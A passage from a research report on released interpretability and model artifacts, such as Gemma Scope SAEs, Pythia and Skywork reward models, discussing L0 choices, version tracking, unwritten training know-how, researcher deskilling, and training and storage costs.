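the average similarity between pairs of latents, ignoring sign. On the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0, with three seeds each. In both models, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and performance on the probing tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues peaked at around the same value.

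In a quick search of Neuronpedia, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 below 100 is very common, even for SAEs trained on large language models. Gemma Scope is a close comparison because it covers the same model as their study, Gemma 2 2B. Most of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Neuronpedia features for that model have an L0 between 70 and 83. These SAEs have half as many latents as those in the study, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the best L0 to be lower for narrower SAEs. In the artificial data, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6 when they halved the number of latents. The right L0 for these Gemma Scope SAEs may therefore be below 200.

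Google kept L0 low in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs that cover every layer with target L0s of 10 and 100, and those at the four selected layers with 10, 50 and 150. For most purposes, Google DeepMind recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 and about 262,000 latents. By the reasoning in *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE that wide should need a higher L0. But Gemma 3 is a different model, Matryoshka training changes what the latents learn, and nobody has shown that 200 is the right L0 for these SAEs.

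Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using their measure with other tests. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B it hardly changed over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one. It also agreed less well with the probing results at high L0. A whole SAE may not have a single correct L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

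Other evidence is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found that L0 had no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. This counts against the idea that low-L0 latents badly mix unrelated concepts, unless the test is too crude to detect this. A latent with a small amount of an unrelated concept might still be most active on the same texts and get the same description. A correct L0 also isn't enough by itself. When Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the true L0 on artificial data, most designs still recovered fewer than a tenth of the directions.

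Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that low L0 helps explain the poor steering results in AxBench, which used Gemma Scope. Steering with a latent that mixes several concepts would push the language model towards all of them at once. If they are right, some of the criticism of SAEs as a method should be aimed at one setting in the published files. Low L0 can't be the whole explanation, because Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from the same weights by choosing and labelling the latents differently.

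Users can partly check the setting themselves. The measure needs only the decoder weights, so anyone can compute it for the three L0 levels that Google published at a given layer and width. If it is still falling as L0 rises from 50 to 150, the sparser SAEs are probably mixing concepts. A user of either suite can also repeat an analysis with the densest SAE available and see whether the result changes.

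### How users hear about a correction

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository that keeps earlier versions of its files and gives every saved change its own identifier. Code that names only the model loads the newest version. Adding the identifier pins the download to one version, so the same code will load the same weights next year.

Pythia's sample code requests a revision called "step3000", which is a branch that EleutherAI can point to new files at any time. The branch name tells users how far training had gone, but they need the commit identifier to know which upload they received. Two groups that load the standard 2.8B model with identical code, one before EleutherAI repairs its files and one after, could therefore get different weights.

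Even careful readers can have trouble telling whether a file has changed. Skywork's model card for the corrected 27B model gives sample scores for two answers to an arithmetic question, 0.56 for the right answer and −8.5 for the wrong one. A copy of Skywork's GitHub page gives 4.59 and −18.1 for the same answers and model name. The scores may differ because of software, since Skywork warns that one default setting can badly degrade this model's performance, but one page could also contain an error or describe different weights. An identifier for the weights beside each pair of scores would have let users check whether the file had changed.

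A change log helps only if its entries are informative. Skywork (2024) kept a history for the corrected 8B model, with a run of entries from October 2024 that read "Update README.md". These show that someone edited the description, but users have to compare versions to learn what changed. Pythia's model card is much better because it explains each change in the training and the effect EleutherAI found.

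That explanation is on the page for the new models, however, and the people who most need a warning are looking at the old ones. In March 2026, Skywork's page for its first 27B model still had no warning about contamination or link to the corrected version, and it still advertised the model's first place on the leaderboard. The main clue was Skywork's label in the file listing, which gave the training data as "v0.1" and was meaningful only to a reader who knew that v0.2 exists.

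Wang points out that Skywork released the dataset without a version number and added "v0.1" only after v0.2 appeared. The first models never got a version number, so someone who searches for "Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B" and picks the exact match gets the uncorrected model.

Most users of the 27B model seem to have switched to the corrected version. The first version had 94 downloads in a month in early 2026, and the corrected one had 2,387 in a month that spring. The 8B model may be different. The software vendor Mixpeek's listing, *Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B*, showed about 12,000 monthly downloads of the uncorrected version in July 2026. Automated programs may account for many of these, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers still rely on that version.

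Switching to a corrected version can also take more than changing the model name. Skywork altered the first models' conversation template so that the start-of-text token would not appear twice. For the corrected models, it tells users to remove the duplicate themselves. Anyone who only changes the name in the old sample code will therefore feed the model two start tokens and may get slightly wrong scores without any error message.

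Teaching materials can help move newcomers to a better version. Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would replace the first Gemma Scope with the second in its exercises. Published papers are harder to update. Even Skywork's card for the corrected 27B model lists the first models third and eleventh in its leaderboard table, with no note beside their scores that they are contaminated.

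Version numbers can't alert anyone to a problem like low L0, because the files don't change when researchers question a setting in a conference paper. A dated list of known problems on each artifact's page could cover both this case and the shared seed in Gemma Scope, if the developer were willing to include outside criticism. When a developer replaces files, the old page should link to the new one, as the Protein Data Bank does for superseded protein structures. Deleting the old weights would protect new users more reliably, but it would prevent anyone from checking the papers that used them.

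## What training know-how does a release leave unwritten?

EleutherAI had already trained one Pythia suite before it trained the corrected one, but an outside group that wants to fix a published artifact, or make one for a newer language model, has to learn how from papers and code. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how well scientists in another field learned a technique from written instructions.

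### Building a laser from instructions

The test case in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and Collins visited seven British laboratories in the summer of 1971 that had built one or were trying to. The laser was small, its equipment cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days.

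Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Even then, first attempts often failed, and the builders had to go back with more questions. In two failed attempts, the adviser "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

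Competing groups deliberately withheld some of what they knew, answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to machine them that precisely found it impossible, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. But another British laboratory had a working laser whose electrodes were filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had one whose electrodes were lengths of aluminium banister rail.

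The study was small, and many of the early articles were meant to claim priority rather than to teach. Collins doesn't claim that building the laser from text is impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but one American group still began by phoning its authors about the tolerances.

One British laboratory bought a finished laser after its own attempt failed. A laser sent by post would have given a laboratory a beam, which was all that three of the seven mainly wanted. The laboratory could also have confirmed that the design worked and measured every part. But the laser wouldn't have shown that the electrodes could be rough, or which of its many dimensions mattered. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

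Copying can also pass on details that nobody understands. Collins later wrote that builders had copied a short lead at the top of the laser without knowing that its electrical properties mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, questions whether this was knowledge at all, since nobody knew the lead's length was important. Either way, copying gave the builders a working part that written instructions would have left out.

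A file of weights is easier to use than a laser sent by post, because every copy behaves like the original, but it is a worse guide to making another. The laser's parts can be measured, whereas an SAE's weights don't include its learning rate, batch size or the order of its training text. Researchers can occasionally work out a missing step from an artifact's behaviour, as Huang and colleagues did with OpenAI's summaries. The training code is a better guide because it includes settings that its developers never thought to mention.

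### What two SAE reports record

The papers on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are also guides to training SAEs, and both contain a good deal of practical detail.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00007, reached after 1,000 steps | 0.0008, reached after 10,000 steps; falls to zero over the last fifth of training |
| Introducing sparsity | Penalty rises from zero over 10,000 steps | Number of active latents falls from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training |
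| Starting weights | Random decoder, copied into the encoder; biases zero | The same |
| Batch size | 4,096 | Not in the paper |
| Length of training | 4 to 16 billion tokens | Not in the paper |
| Training text | In-house | Public |
| Training code | In-house, with a public tutorial | Public |
| Signs of a bad run | Effects of a wrong bandwidth | Limits on silent and overactive latents |

Lieberum and colleagues are most useful on handling data. Eight billion activation vectors from one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes of disk, but storing them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than computing them again. Training one SAE at full speed means reading more than a gibibyte per second, so the team had several training jobs share each data server. One batch for an SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight TPU chips, so a run of 8 billion tokens should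 take about 24 hours. If a newcomer's run on the same hardware is on track to take a week, they can tell that something is slowing it down.

He and colleagues explain that they computed the vectors during training instead of storing them because this lets a group train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100 chip. But the language model then has to recompute the same vectors for every further SAE at that position.

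They also published a test of one of their settings. When they allowed only 50 active latents from the start, many latents stayed inactive for about the first third of training. Starting with 4,096 and gradually reducing the number fixed this and sped up convergence, although the final error was the same.

They give unusually concrete advice on recognising a bad run. They consider it satisfactory if about 10% of latents stay silent over 100,000 tokens, and they aim for fewer than 2% of latents to be active on more than a tenth of tokens. In their smaller SAEs, that means roughly 3,300 silent latents and at most about 650 overactive ones. They warn that larger SAEs may have more silent latents.

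### What a second team would lack

A team that followed either paper would learn little about how the researchers chose their settings. The two learning rates differ by a factor of 11, but they aren't directly comparable because Lieberum and colleagues scaled their activation vectors to a length of about 1 and He and colleagues scaled theirs to 64. Neither group reports results for other rates. He and colleagues write that lowering the rate at the end of training "significantly benefits SAE training" but give no figures, and Lieberum and colleagues don't mention doing it.

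The groups also disagree about technique. Gemma Scope removes the part of each update that would change the length of a decoder vector. Llama Scope suggests that this may make training less efficient and redesigns the TopK step to avoid it. A newcomer therefore has two methods that work but can't tell which parts of one would be safe to use in the other.

McDougall and colleagues lengthened the sparsity warm-up from 10,000 to 50,000 steps for Gemma Scope 2 without saying why. The shorter warm-up may have failed with their new penalty, or they may just have been cautious. They kept the first suite's shuffling method, although Lieberum and colleagues had written that the effect of a perfect shuffle "was not systematically checked". That admission is valuable because readers can see which part of the recipe is a guess. But if better shuffling matters, both suites have the same weakness.

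Releases mostly leave failed runs undocumented. Lieberum and colleagues describe what happens when the bandwidth is too large or too small, but not which values they tried or how early in a run the problem appears. McDougall and colleagues do report one failed attempt, which other teams can now skip. They first built the starting weights for their multi-layer artifacts by joining SAEs from separate layers, which gave them several latents for much the same concept. They fixed this by working upwards from the earliest layer and, for each latent they picked, excluding the most similar latents in later layers.

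Reporting how many runs failed would be an easy improvement. In a later study of physicists, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) proposes that papers state how many attempts the first success took and how many a new one takes now. In his made-up example, the first success took 165 runs over 17 months, and each new sample now takes about seven. A newcomer who has failed five times would then know whether to keep going. Collins concedes that scientists may see such a statement as an admission of weakness.

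Google released none of its training code except Mishax and the tutorial that McDougall and colleagues link to. The tutorial teaches the JumpReLU method, but a team planning hundreds of SAEs would have to build its own system of data servers. Google's second suite doesn't test whether the first paper is enough to work from, because five of the second paper's six authors had worked on the first, and they adapted the original code.

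He and colleagues had more trouble reproducing the TopK design as OpenAI researchers had published it. Their reproduction explained at least 5 percentage points less variance than their own modified design. They suspected bugs in their code but put off investigating. Until someone finds the cause, the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better.

SAE training is still much easier to learn from a distance than laser building was. He et al. trained 256 SAEs at a university, and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs reuse Google's bandwidth, which their makers presumably read about. Papers and code seem to be enough for training a working SAE, but they give a newcomer much less help in judging whether a better one was possible.

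### A failure in Meta's logbook

Some developers of language models have published records of the training process. The best known are for Meta AI's OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI announced the release of all its development notes, including a day-to-day logbook. The logbook is 114 pages long and covers the work of the engineers on call during the run, according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*. Meta completed the set in June 2022 by releasing logbooks for the smaller models, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta open sources OPT-66B*.

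The main technical problem was divergence, in which the model's prediction error rises and the run can't continue normally. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they recovered by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoint had to come from before the problem began, and they found two warning signs that helped them choose it.

Meta computed with 16-bit numbers, which round very small gradients to zero. To prevent this, the training program multiplies the loss by a scaling factor before it computes the gradients, and reduces that factor whenever a number gets too large to represent. When the run diverged, the factor tended to crash to zero. The other sign of divergence was a sudden growth in the activations of the model's last layer. The team picked restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations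 would shrink again.

No one can learn this from the final weights. Each restart removed the failed stretch from the model's history, and the scaling factor is part of the training program, not the model. Even a full set of checkpoints from the surviving run would leave out the failed stretches.

A list of the planned settings would also have been misleading. Meta's team planned for the learning rate to rise to a peak and then fall steadily, but had to change it repeatedly during the run.

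Zhang and colleagues also report remedies that failed or only sometimes worked. The model soon stopped improving when they switched to a simpler optimizer, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run only some of the time. They also left parts of the Pile out of the training text because those parts had tended to make the gradients spike in tests at 1.3 billion parameters.

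These observations come from one run, and the team often had to act before it could test a remedy properly. The warning signs were correlated with divergence, but nobody showed that they cause it. Many newer runs use bfloat16, a number format that rarely needs a scaling factor, so their engineers would have to rely on other signs.

The record of hardware faults is probably less outdated. Over two months, faults caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The team also swapped out over 100 machines. Lockwood estimates that the run made progress only 52–59% of the time, so a newcomer who planned only for the computing time would need almost twice as many days as expected.

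Other groups have kept similar records. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online handbook, lists logbooks for several large models and calls them one of the best sources on unstable training and how to choose settings. They include the logbooks that BigScience, an open research collaboration, kept for its BLOOM model and earlier experiments. Hugging Face published its Smol Training Playbook in 2025, and the Marin project publishes its experiment records.

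Practitioners also pass on this kind of knowledge in person. Argonne National Laboratory's course slides, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), present "do-this-not-that" lessons from runs on the laboratory's own supercomputers, including how to handle failures and restart automatically. The course is for people who know supercomputing but may be new to training language models, so even experienced engineers apparently have something to learn from these lessons.

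### Do weights make people write less?

Publishing weights could weaken the incentive to explain how to train them. Researchers who don't have the weights must ask for the missing settings before they can do anything, but once the weights are published, most can start work at once and will mostly ask how to load them. A developer who answers those questions can satisfy nearly every user without describing any failed runs. The weights also prove that the developer succeeded, and proving success was the main purpose of the early laser articles.

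Gemma Scope fits this account, since Google published the weights and detailed loading instructions but kept the training text and most of the code private. But Meta published a logbook with OPT, and He and colleagues released their training code with Llama Scope even though they wanted to spare others the training. Companies also have other reasons to keep text and code private, and might have written no more if they had kept the weights private too. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar projects that did and didn't publish weights, which nobody seems to have done.

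### Checking one's own run against published weights

Published weights can also help people who do want to train. Someone training an SAE can't tell at once whether it works, as a laser builder could, because an SAE always produces some output and the field has no agreed measure of quality. A newcomer can train an SAE for the same layer as a published one, with the same width and L0, and score both on the same text with the same code. If the published SAE gets its published score and the new one does worse, the scoring code is probably sound and the fault lies in the training or its data. If the published SAE also scores badly, the first things to check are the scoring code and the loading steps.

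Zhang and colleagues used a limited version of this check. OPT roughly matched GPT-3's published results on ten of 16 tasks but did worse on a reading test called MultiRC. GPT-3's weights were private, but OpenAI let customers query the model, so the team ran their own version of MultiRC on it. They could not reproduce GPT-3's published score, which suggests that at least part of the gap came from the test and not from OPT's training.

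Checkpoints allow a closer comparison because they can show when a run starts to go wrong. In the rerun of Pythia described earlier, such a comparison also turned up evidence that the original "deduplicated" 2.8B model had trained on the wrong data. For most SAEs in the Llama Scope and Gemma Scope suites, however, a newcomer can compare only the end of a run, because the Llama Scope paper plots training at only one layer and the Gemma Scope paper evaluates only finished SAEs.

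In either case, the comparison can reveal a problem but not its cause. A low score could come from the learning rate, the shuffling or a bug, and a newcomer would need something like Meta's logbook to narrow it down. Matching individual latents is also a poor test, because two sound runs with different seeds can share fewer than half of them. Comparing overall scores is safer, ideally against published runs from several seeds, which show how much variation is normal.

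A reference is useful only if its description is right. Collins followed a group of physicists at Glasgow University who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings once set vibrating. A visitor from Moscow left them a crystal that he said would ring for a very long time. They spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, but it never rang for nearly that long. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

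The Glasgow group kept trying because they had worked beside the visitor and trusted him, and in 1999 they succeeded with another crystal. People who download weights need less trust because they can measure the artifact themselves before trying to match it.

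## Do researchers lose the ability to train what they can download?

Someone who trains an SAE can check it against published weights, but if good SAEs are free to download, fewer people will train their own. People who have never trained one may find it harder to tell a good SAE from a bad one, so defects in the published weights could go unnoticed. The field could also come to depend on the few groups that still train SAEs.

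Nobody seems to have measured whether interpretability researchers are losing the ability to train SAEs. A direct test would follow researchers for several years and check whether they can still train a working SAE and spot a faulty one. The available evidence is indirect and comes from molecular biology, where researchers began buying materials they used to make, and from the SAEs that people outside the main suppliers still train.

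### Kits and standard methods in molecular biology

Early molecular biologists made much of their own equipment. In *From Genes to Ecosystems*, Van Montagu (2026) recalls blowing glass flasks and calibrating every pipette by hand. Companies later sold purified enzymes, automated instruments, and kits that combined chemicals with instructions.

Standard methods let many people do work they could not have done before. Fujimura studied American cancer laboratories up to 1986 in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*. Separating DNA by length in a centrifuge had required "golden hands", and few researchers tried it. Such experiments became much more common once companies sold equipment for electrophoresis, which separates DNA in a gel with an electric field. The chemist Walter Gilbert gave a DNA sequencing project to a student who had never sequenced anything, and the student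 correctly sequenced about 1,000 bases in seven months. By 1986, machines routinely did work that had once been enough for a thesis.

Few people had ever been good with the centrifuge, so the number who could separate DNA rose even as a smaller share of them had the old skill. Similarly, the number of people who can train a sparse autoencoder may grow even as they become a smaller share of those who use one.

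Fujimura also describes a conference talk that promoted cancer gene research to cell biologists. According to one person she interviewed, most of the audience were awed and could not evaluate the difficulties in the data. This supports the worry that people who adopt a ready-made package can't judge it, but it is a single account. The listeners were also new to the subject, so they hadn't lost a skill they once had.

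Standardisation didn't make practice unnecessary either. Jordan and Lynch (1992), in *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*, studied the plasmid prep, a routine way of extracting small rings of DNA from bacteria. Manuals described it, suppliers sold kits for it, and senior scientists gave it to juniors as a chore. In one case, retold in the newsletter article *The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch*, a new postdoctoral researcher called Edward asked nine colleagues how they did the prep and got nine different methods. His own preps started working only after many mistakes, and he couldn't say what had changed.

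In another laboratory, the head ordered everyone to follow a supplier's protocol exactly. The results were acceptable, but one technician, who had been leaving out two steps without realising it, got "superb" results. The shorter version also took two hours instead of three, so the whole laboratory adopted it. Although everyone there could already do the prep, nobody had known that the two steps were unnecessary.

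Downloading an SAE is more like ordering a purified enzyme from a catalogue than using a plasmid kit, because the user does no training. People who use a kit still do the prep themselves and see it fail. A software library such as SAELens is closer to a kit, since it supplies the training code but leaves the user to run it and choose the settings.

Critics of laboratory kits worry that users no longer understand the methods they use. Van Montagu complains that people can now copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction "without knowing why". Drawing on interviews, advertisements and online forums, Stevens (2013) warns in *Buy-ology* that such ignorance could lead to badly designed experiments, misread results or an inability to innovate. *Rediscovery in science* adds that researchers often choose a kit because it is available, and that few adapt it to their own case. Interpretability researchers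 also choose what is available, as Wu and colleagues did when they picked Gemma 2 for AxBench.

None of these critics measured how often kits cause such problems. The best example of the benefits of understanding a method is an anecdote in Perkel's *The Trouble with Kits*. In 1975, researchers at Stanford were using Ed Southern's new method for detecting DNA. Jim Alwine, a postdoc there, studied how it worked and wondered whether it could detect RNA too. RNA didn't stick to the usual material, so he and his colleagues developed a special paper that held it, and their method became known as the Northern blot. But the others at Stanford were using Southern's method productively without inventing anything, and the field needed only one group to take the next step.

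### Who still trains SAEs?

Most groups still cannot train a large suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology (He, Wang and colleagues) used 14 data-centre GPUs for their Qwen3 SAEs and still covered only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the large suites come from Google, Alibaba and Fudan University.

A supplier's choices can also spread to other suppliers. He, Wang and colleagues adopted the JumpReLU design partly because it had worked well in Gemma Scope, but they used a learning rate almost three times Google's and batches five times as large.

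Newcomers also learn on the large suites, though the evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of the ARENA course's planned move to Gemma Scope 2. A course that uses downloaded SAEs in some exercises can still teach students to train their own in others.

Small groups and individuals were still training SAEs in 2026. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (Kroonen AI, 2026) describes an SAE that a small company trained in about four hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. At the stated speed, recording the language model's activations took about two and a half of those hours. Ding, Xu and colleagues trained *REINS-SAE*, which covers every layer of two small Qwen3.5 models, for their own paper on refusals. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, published from an individual's account, covers all 64 layers of a much larger model.

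| Language model | SAEs published | Tokens per SAE | Quality figures on the model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1 | 50 million | Final training loss; number of latents that never activate |
| Qwen3.5 2B and 4B | 56 | 350 million | Reconstruction error; L0; share of latents that never activate |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64 | 110 million | Unexplained variance; effect of removing code-related latents |

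These runs were short compared with Google's, which trained each Gemma Scope SAE on at least 4 billion tokens, 11 to 80 times as many as the small projects used. But the small projects also had needs that the general suites weren't made to meet. Kroonen AI wanted to compare the ordinary Qwen model with a version it had fine-tuned for a particular personality, and nobody else could have published an SAE for that version. Ding and colleagues added 50 million tokens from two safety datasets to their training text. The maker of the Qwen3.8 SAEs wanted to use them to speed up code generation, and so trained them only on code-related text.

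Free software makes it easier for researchers to train their own sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used SAELens to train the SAEs in their artificial tests, and others can start from the Llama Scope code or Google's tutorial. Nobody has counted independently trained SAEs from year to year, so it's unclear whether the large releases discourage people from training their own or help them learn how.

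### Can people who train SAEs also judge them?

Someone can finish a training run without being able to tell whether the result is good. Kroonen AI's model card lists all 16,384 latents as having become active at some point, but it doesn't include L0, so a user can't tell whether ten or ten thousand are active on a typical token. It also omits unexplained variance and any measure of how much the SAE worsens the language model's predictions.

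Kroonen AI also reports that its fine-tuned model developed latents that the ordinary model lacks. It compared only one SAE from each model, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that many of the "new" latents could have come from retraining the SAE alone. A second SAE on the ordinary model would have shown how much SAEs differ by chance. The company didn't release the fine-tuned model's SAE, so others can't check the comparison.

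The other two projects tell users more. Ding and colleagues report average reconstruction errors of about 10% and 11% for their two models, and warn that such figures don't establish what any single latent means. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* still includes an earlier version, trained on fewer than half as many tokens, because it reconstructs the model's reasoning text better. Three model cards are too few to show how common either level of care is, and Kroonen AI may have made measurements that it didn't publish.

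Researchers who don't train models can still find some defects, such as the Pythia model that was probably trained on the wrong data and the weakness in Skywork's experimental reward model. Both defects were in particular files, so testing those files was enough to find them.

Problems with a whole method have been harder to find using downloaded artifacts. No published suite of SAEs comes with known true directions to compare against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to train their own to show that many published SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Paulo and Belrose also had to train SAEs to test the effect of the seed, and Korznikov and colleagues had to do so for their random baselines.

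Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs to test whether a bad L0 can be fixed partway through a run. Using artificial data where the correct L0 was 11, they started one SAE at 20 and another at 2, then moved both gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 of 30,000 steps. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct directions, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. If real SAEs behave the same way, training an overly sparse published SAE for a little longer at a higher L0 may not repair it.

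Researchers have noticed some defects so far, but several of the most important findings came from people outside the main suppliers who could train SAEs themselves. The L0 study, for example, had two authors, both affiliated with the research programme MATS and one at University College London. Losing such people would matter much more than having many users who only download.

### When to train and when to download

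Practitioners have published more advice on which SAE to download than on when to train one. For finding and steering particular behaviours, Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs at four selected layers of each Gemma 3 model. For tracing circuits, it recommends the transcoders that cover every layer, with an extra linear path from input to output. It suggests the narrower transcoders when computation is limited.

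The cases above suggest that downloading sparse autoencoders (SAEs) makes sense when the question is about a language model that a good published suite already covers. They also suggest that training is worthwhile when the question is about SAEs as a method, or when the model or type of text is too unusual for the published suites.

Many biologists would accept a division of labour like this. In the blog post *Ph.D. survival*, biochemistry professor Caplan (2011) argues that buying kits and outsourcing work is probably good for science as long as researchers keep a firm grasp of some key techniques and students understand the concepts behind the rest. Stevens found that kits are often seen as freeing time for "real" scientific problems. Kit manufacturers need to know about standardisation, robustness and quality control, so some of the skill moves to them instead of disappearing.

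Interpretability research has already benefited from released SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues could spend their time testing SAE probes because they didn't have to train the SAEs first. Their negative result was probably more useful to the field than another set of SAEs would have been.

Specialisation works less well when users can't easily check what they receive. A biologist can quickly see whether a purchased enzyme cuts DNA, but SAE researchers have no agreed measure of quality. Suppliers may not look for further flaws, since Google DeepMind's team has moved away from basic research on SAEs. Some users therefore need to know enough about training to look for flaws in the files they download.

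AI coding agents could make it easier to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by writing and running the training code. No study of SAE training seems to have tested whether agents produce good SAEs or can recognise bad ones. If agents can run the training but not judge the result, more people will be able to make an SAE without being able to tell whether it is any good.

Researchers can get some of the relevant experience with little compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger artificial test used only 50 directions and 15 million generated examples, which should be small enough for an ordinary computer. A student who repeated it with different values of L0 would see that the latents mix and that the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mixing.

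Such practice may not prepare anyone to train a large suite, because skill with a standard technique doesn't always carry over to a new case. *Practicing virology* (Scholthof, Washington and colleagues, 2022) describes how a plant virology laboratory tried to repeat a 1934 experiment in which infected pepper plants shed their leaves. The method, rubbing a virus onto a leaf, is simple enough for undergraduate classes, but in the first attempts even the uninfected control plants lost their leaves. The group worked out that the plants were too young and that pepper was unusually sensitive to changes in temperature. The original author had mentioned the effect of cooler temperatures in his papers, but the group noticed this only when they reread them after the failed attempts.

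## Who pays to make, host and maintain released artifacts?

The developer of an artifact pays for the training run and the storage for its data, so researchers who download the artifact avoid those costs. After the release, somebody has to host the files, keep the loading code working, answer users' questions and fix faults. Training and data storage cost much more than this upkeep, but companies have been more willing to pay for them than for years of maintenance.

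### Training and storage

Training an SAE takes a lot of disk space because its training data are activation vectors instead of text. A residual-stream vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens, that comes to

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 115 terabytes for one site in one layer. The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each, would fit in 32 gigabytes. All the sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes. Longer runs, the 27B model and a reserve of spare tokens brought the total to about 20 pebibytes.

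Google stored the vectors because it wanted to train many SAEs at each site, and running Gemma again for each one would have taken more computation than training the SAE. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, so a 9-billion-parameter model needs about 18 billion. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so an SAE with 131,000 latents at this site, which has 0.94 billion parameters, needs about 5.6 billion, or about a third as many.

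Lieberum and colleagues add that computing the vectors during training makes more sense when disk space is short, when the disks are slow, or when a team already knows which settings it wants. Renting space for 115 terabytes costs about 2,300 dollars a month, assuming a monthly price of 20 dollars per terabyte. Recording the vectors again would take about 390 hours on an A100 chip at the speed of EleutherAI's Pythia runs, or 780 dollars at an assumed two dollars an hour. A group that rents everything would need to reuse the vectors about three times in a month to justify storing them. Storage probably costs Google much less, since it owns its disks.

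Training Gemma Scope took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which can also be converted to chip-hours using Pythia. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Pythia-6.9B trained on as many tokens as GPT-3 and took 33,500 A100-hours. GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters, so a fifth of its training equals about five Pythia-6.9B runs, or 170,000 A100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $340,000. This estimate is rough because Google used its own TPU chips.

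In Google DeepMind's announcement of the second suite, McDougall and colleagues reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters.

By the same rule, the eight models in one set of Pythia took about 120,000 A100-hours, and the two sets together took about 240,000. EleutherAI had already trained an earlier version of the suite, so the real total was probably about twice that. Training also needed many GPUs at once. *Pythia* reports training the smallest model on 32 GPUs, where a standard batch size would have allowed only four. This made training faster, but a group without access to a large cluster couldn't have trained the models this way.

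### How much does sharing save?

The compute saved by a release depends on what users would have trained for themselves. If Gemma Scope took 170,000 A100-hours, spread evenly over 2,000 SAEs, each SAE took 85 A100-hours. The table compares three hypothetical groups of users, subtracting the compute Google used from the compute each group avoids using.

| Users | What each would have trained | A100-hours avoided | Net saving |
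|---|---|---|---|
| 5 groups | The whole suite | 850,000 | 680,000 |
| 100 groups | A tenth of the suite | 1,700,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 500 groups | One SAE | 42,500 | −127,500 |

In the last case the release uses more compute than it saves. It could save slightly more than it uses if we also count the compute needed to run the language model and record its activations, but people who need only one SAE can also use less compute by training it on less text, as Kroonen AI did. A suite saves the most compute when users need SAEs for many layers, for example to trace circuits.

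Most users would probably not have trained anything like a full suite, so they benefit mainly by being able to do a study they would otherwise have skipped. That benefit can't be calculated from a compute budget.

The table also leaves out failed and exploratory runs. *Open by design* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploration rather than the final model. In those cases, the whole effort costs 5.6 times as much as the final run. People who only want to use the finished weights avoid that whole cost, but those who want to train the next model avoid the exploration cost only if the developer also publishes what it learned from the exploratory runs, which Ai2 says it aims to do. The estimate is for Ai2's own work, and SAE suites may need less exploration.

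### Hosting and upkeep

The finished files are tiny compared with the data used to produce them. A trillion parameters at 4 bytes each take up 4 terabytes, less than a 20,000th of what Google stored to train Gemma Scope 2. Suites of checkpoints are larger because they include many saved versions of each model. Pythia has 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, for a total of about 7.6 trillion parameters, or 15 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter.

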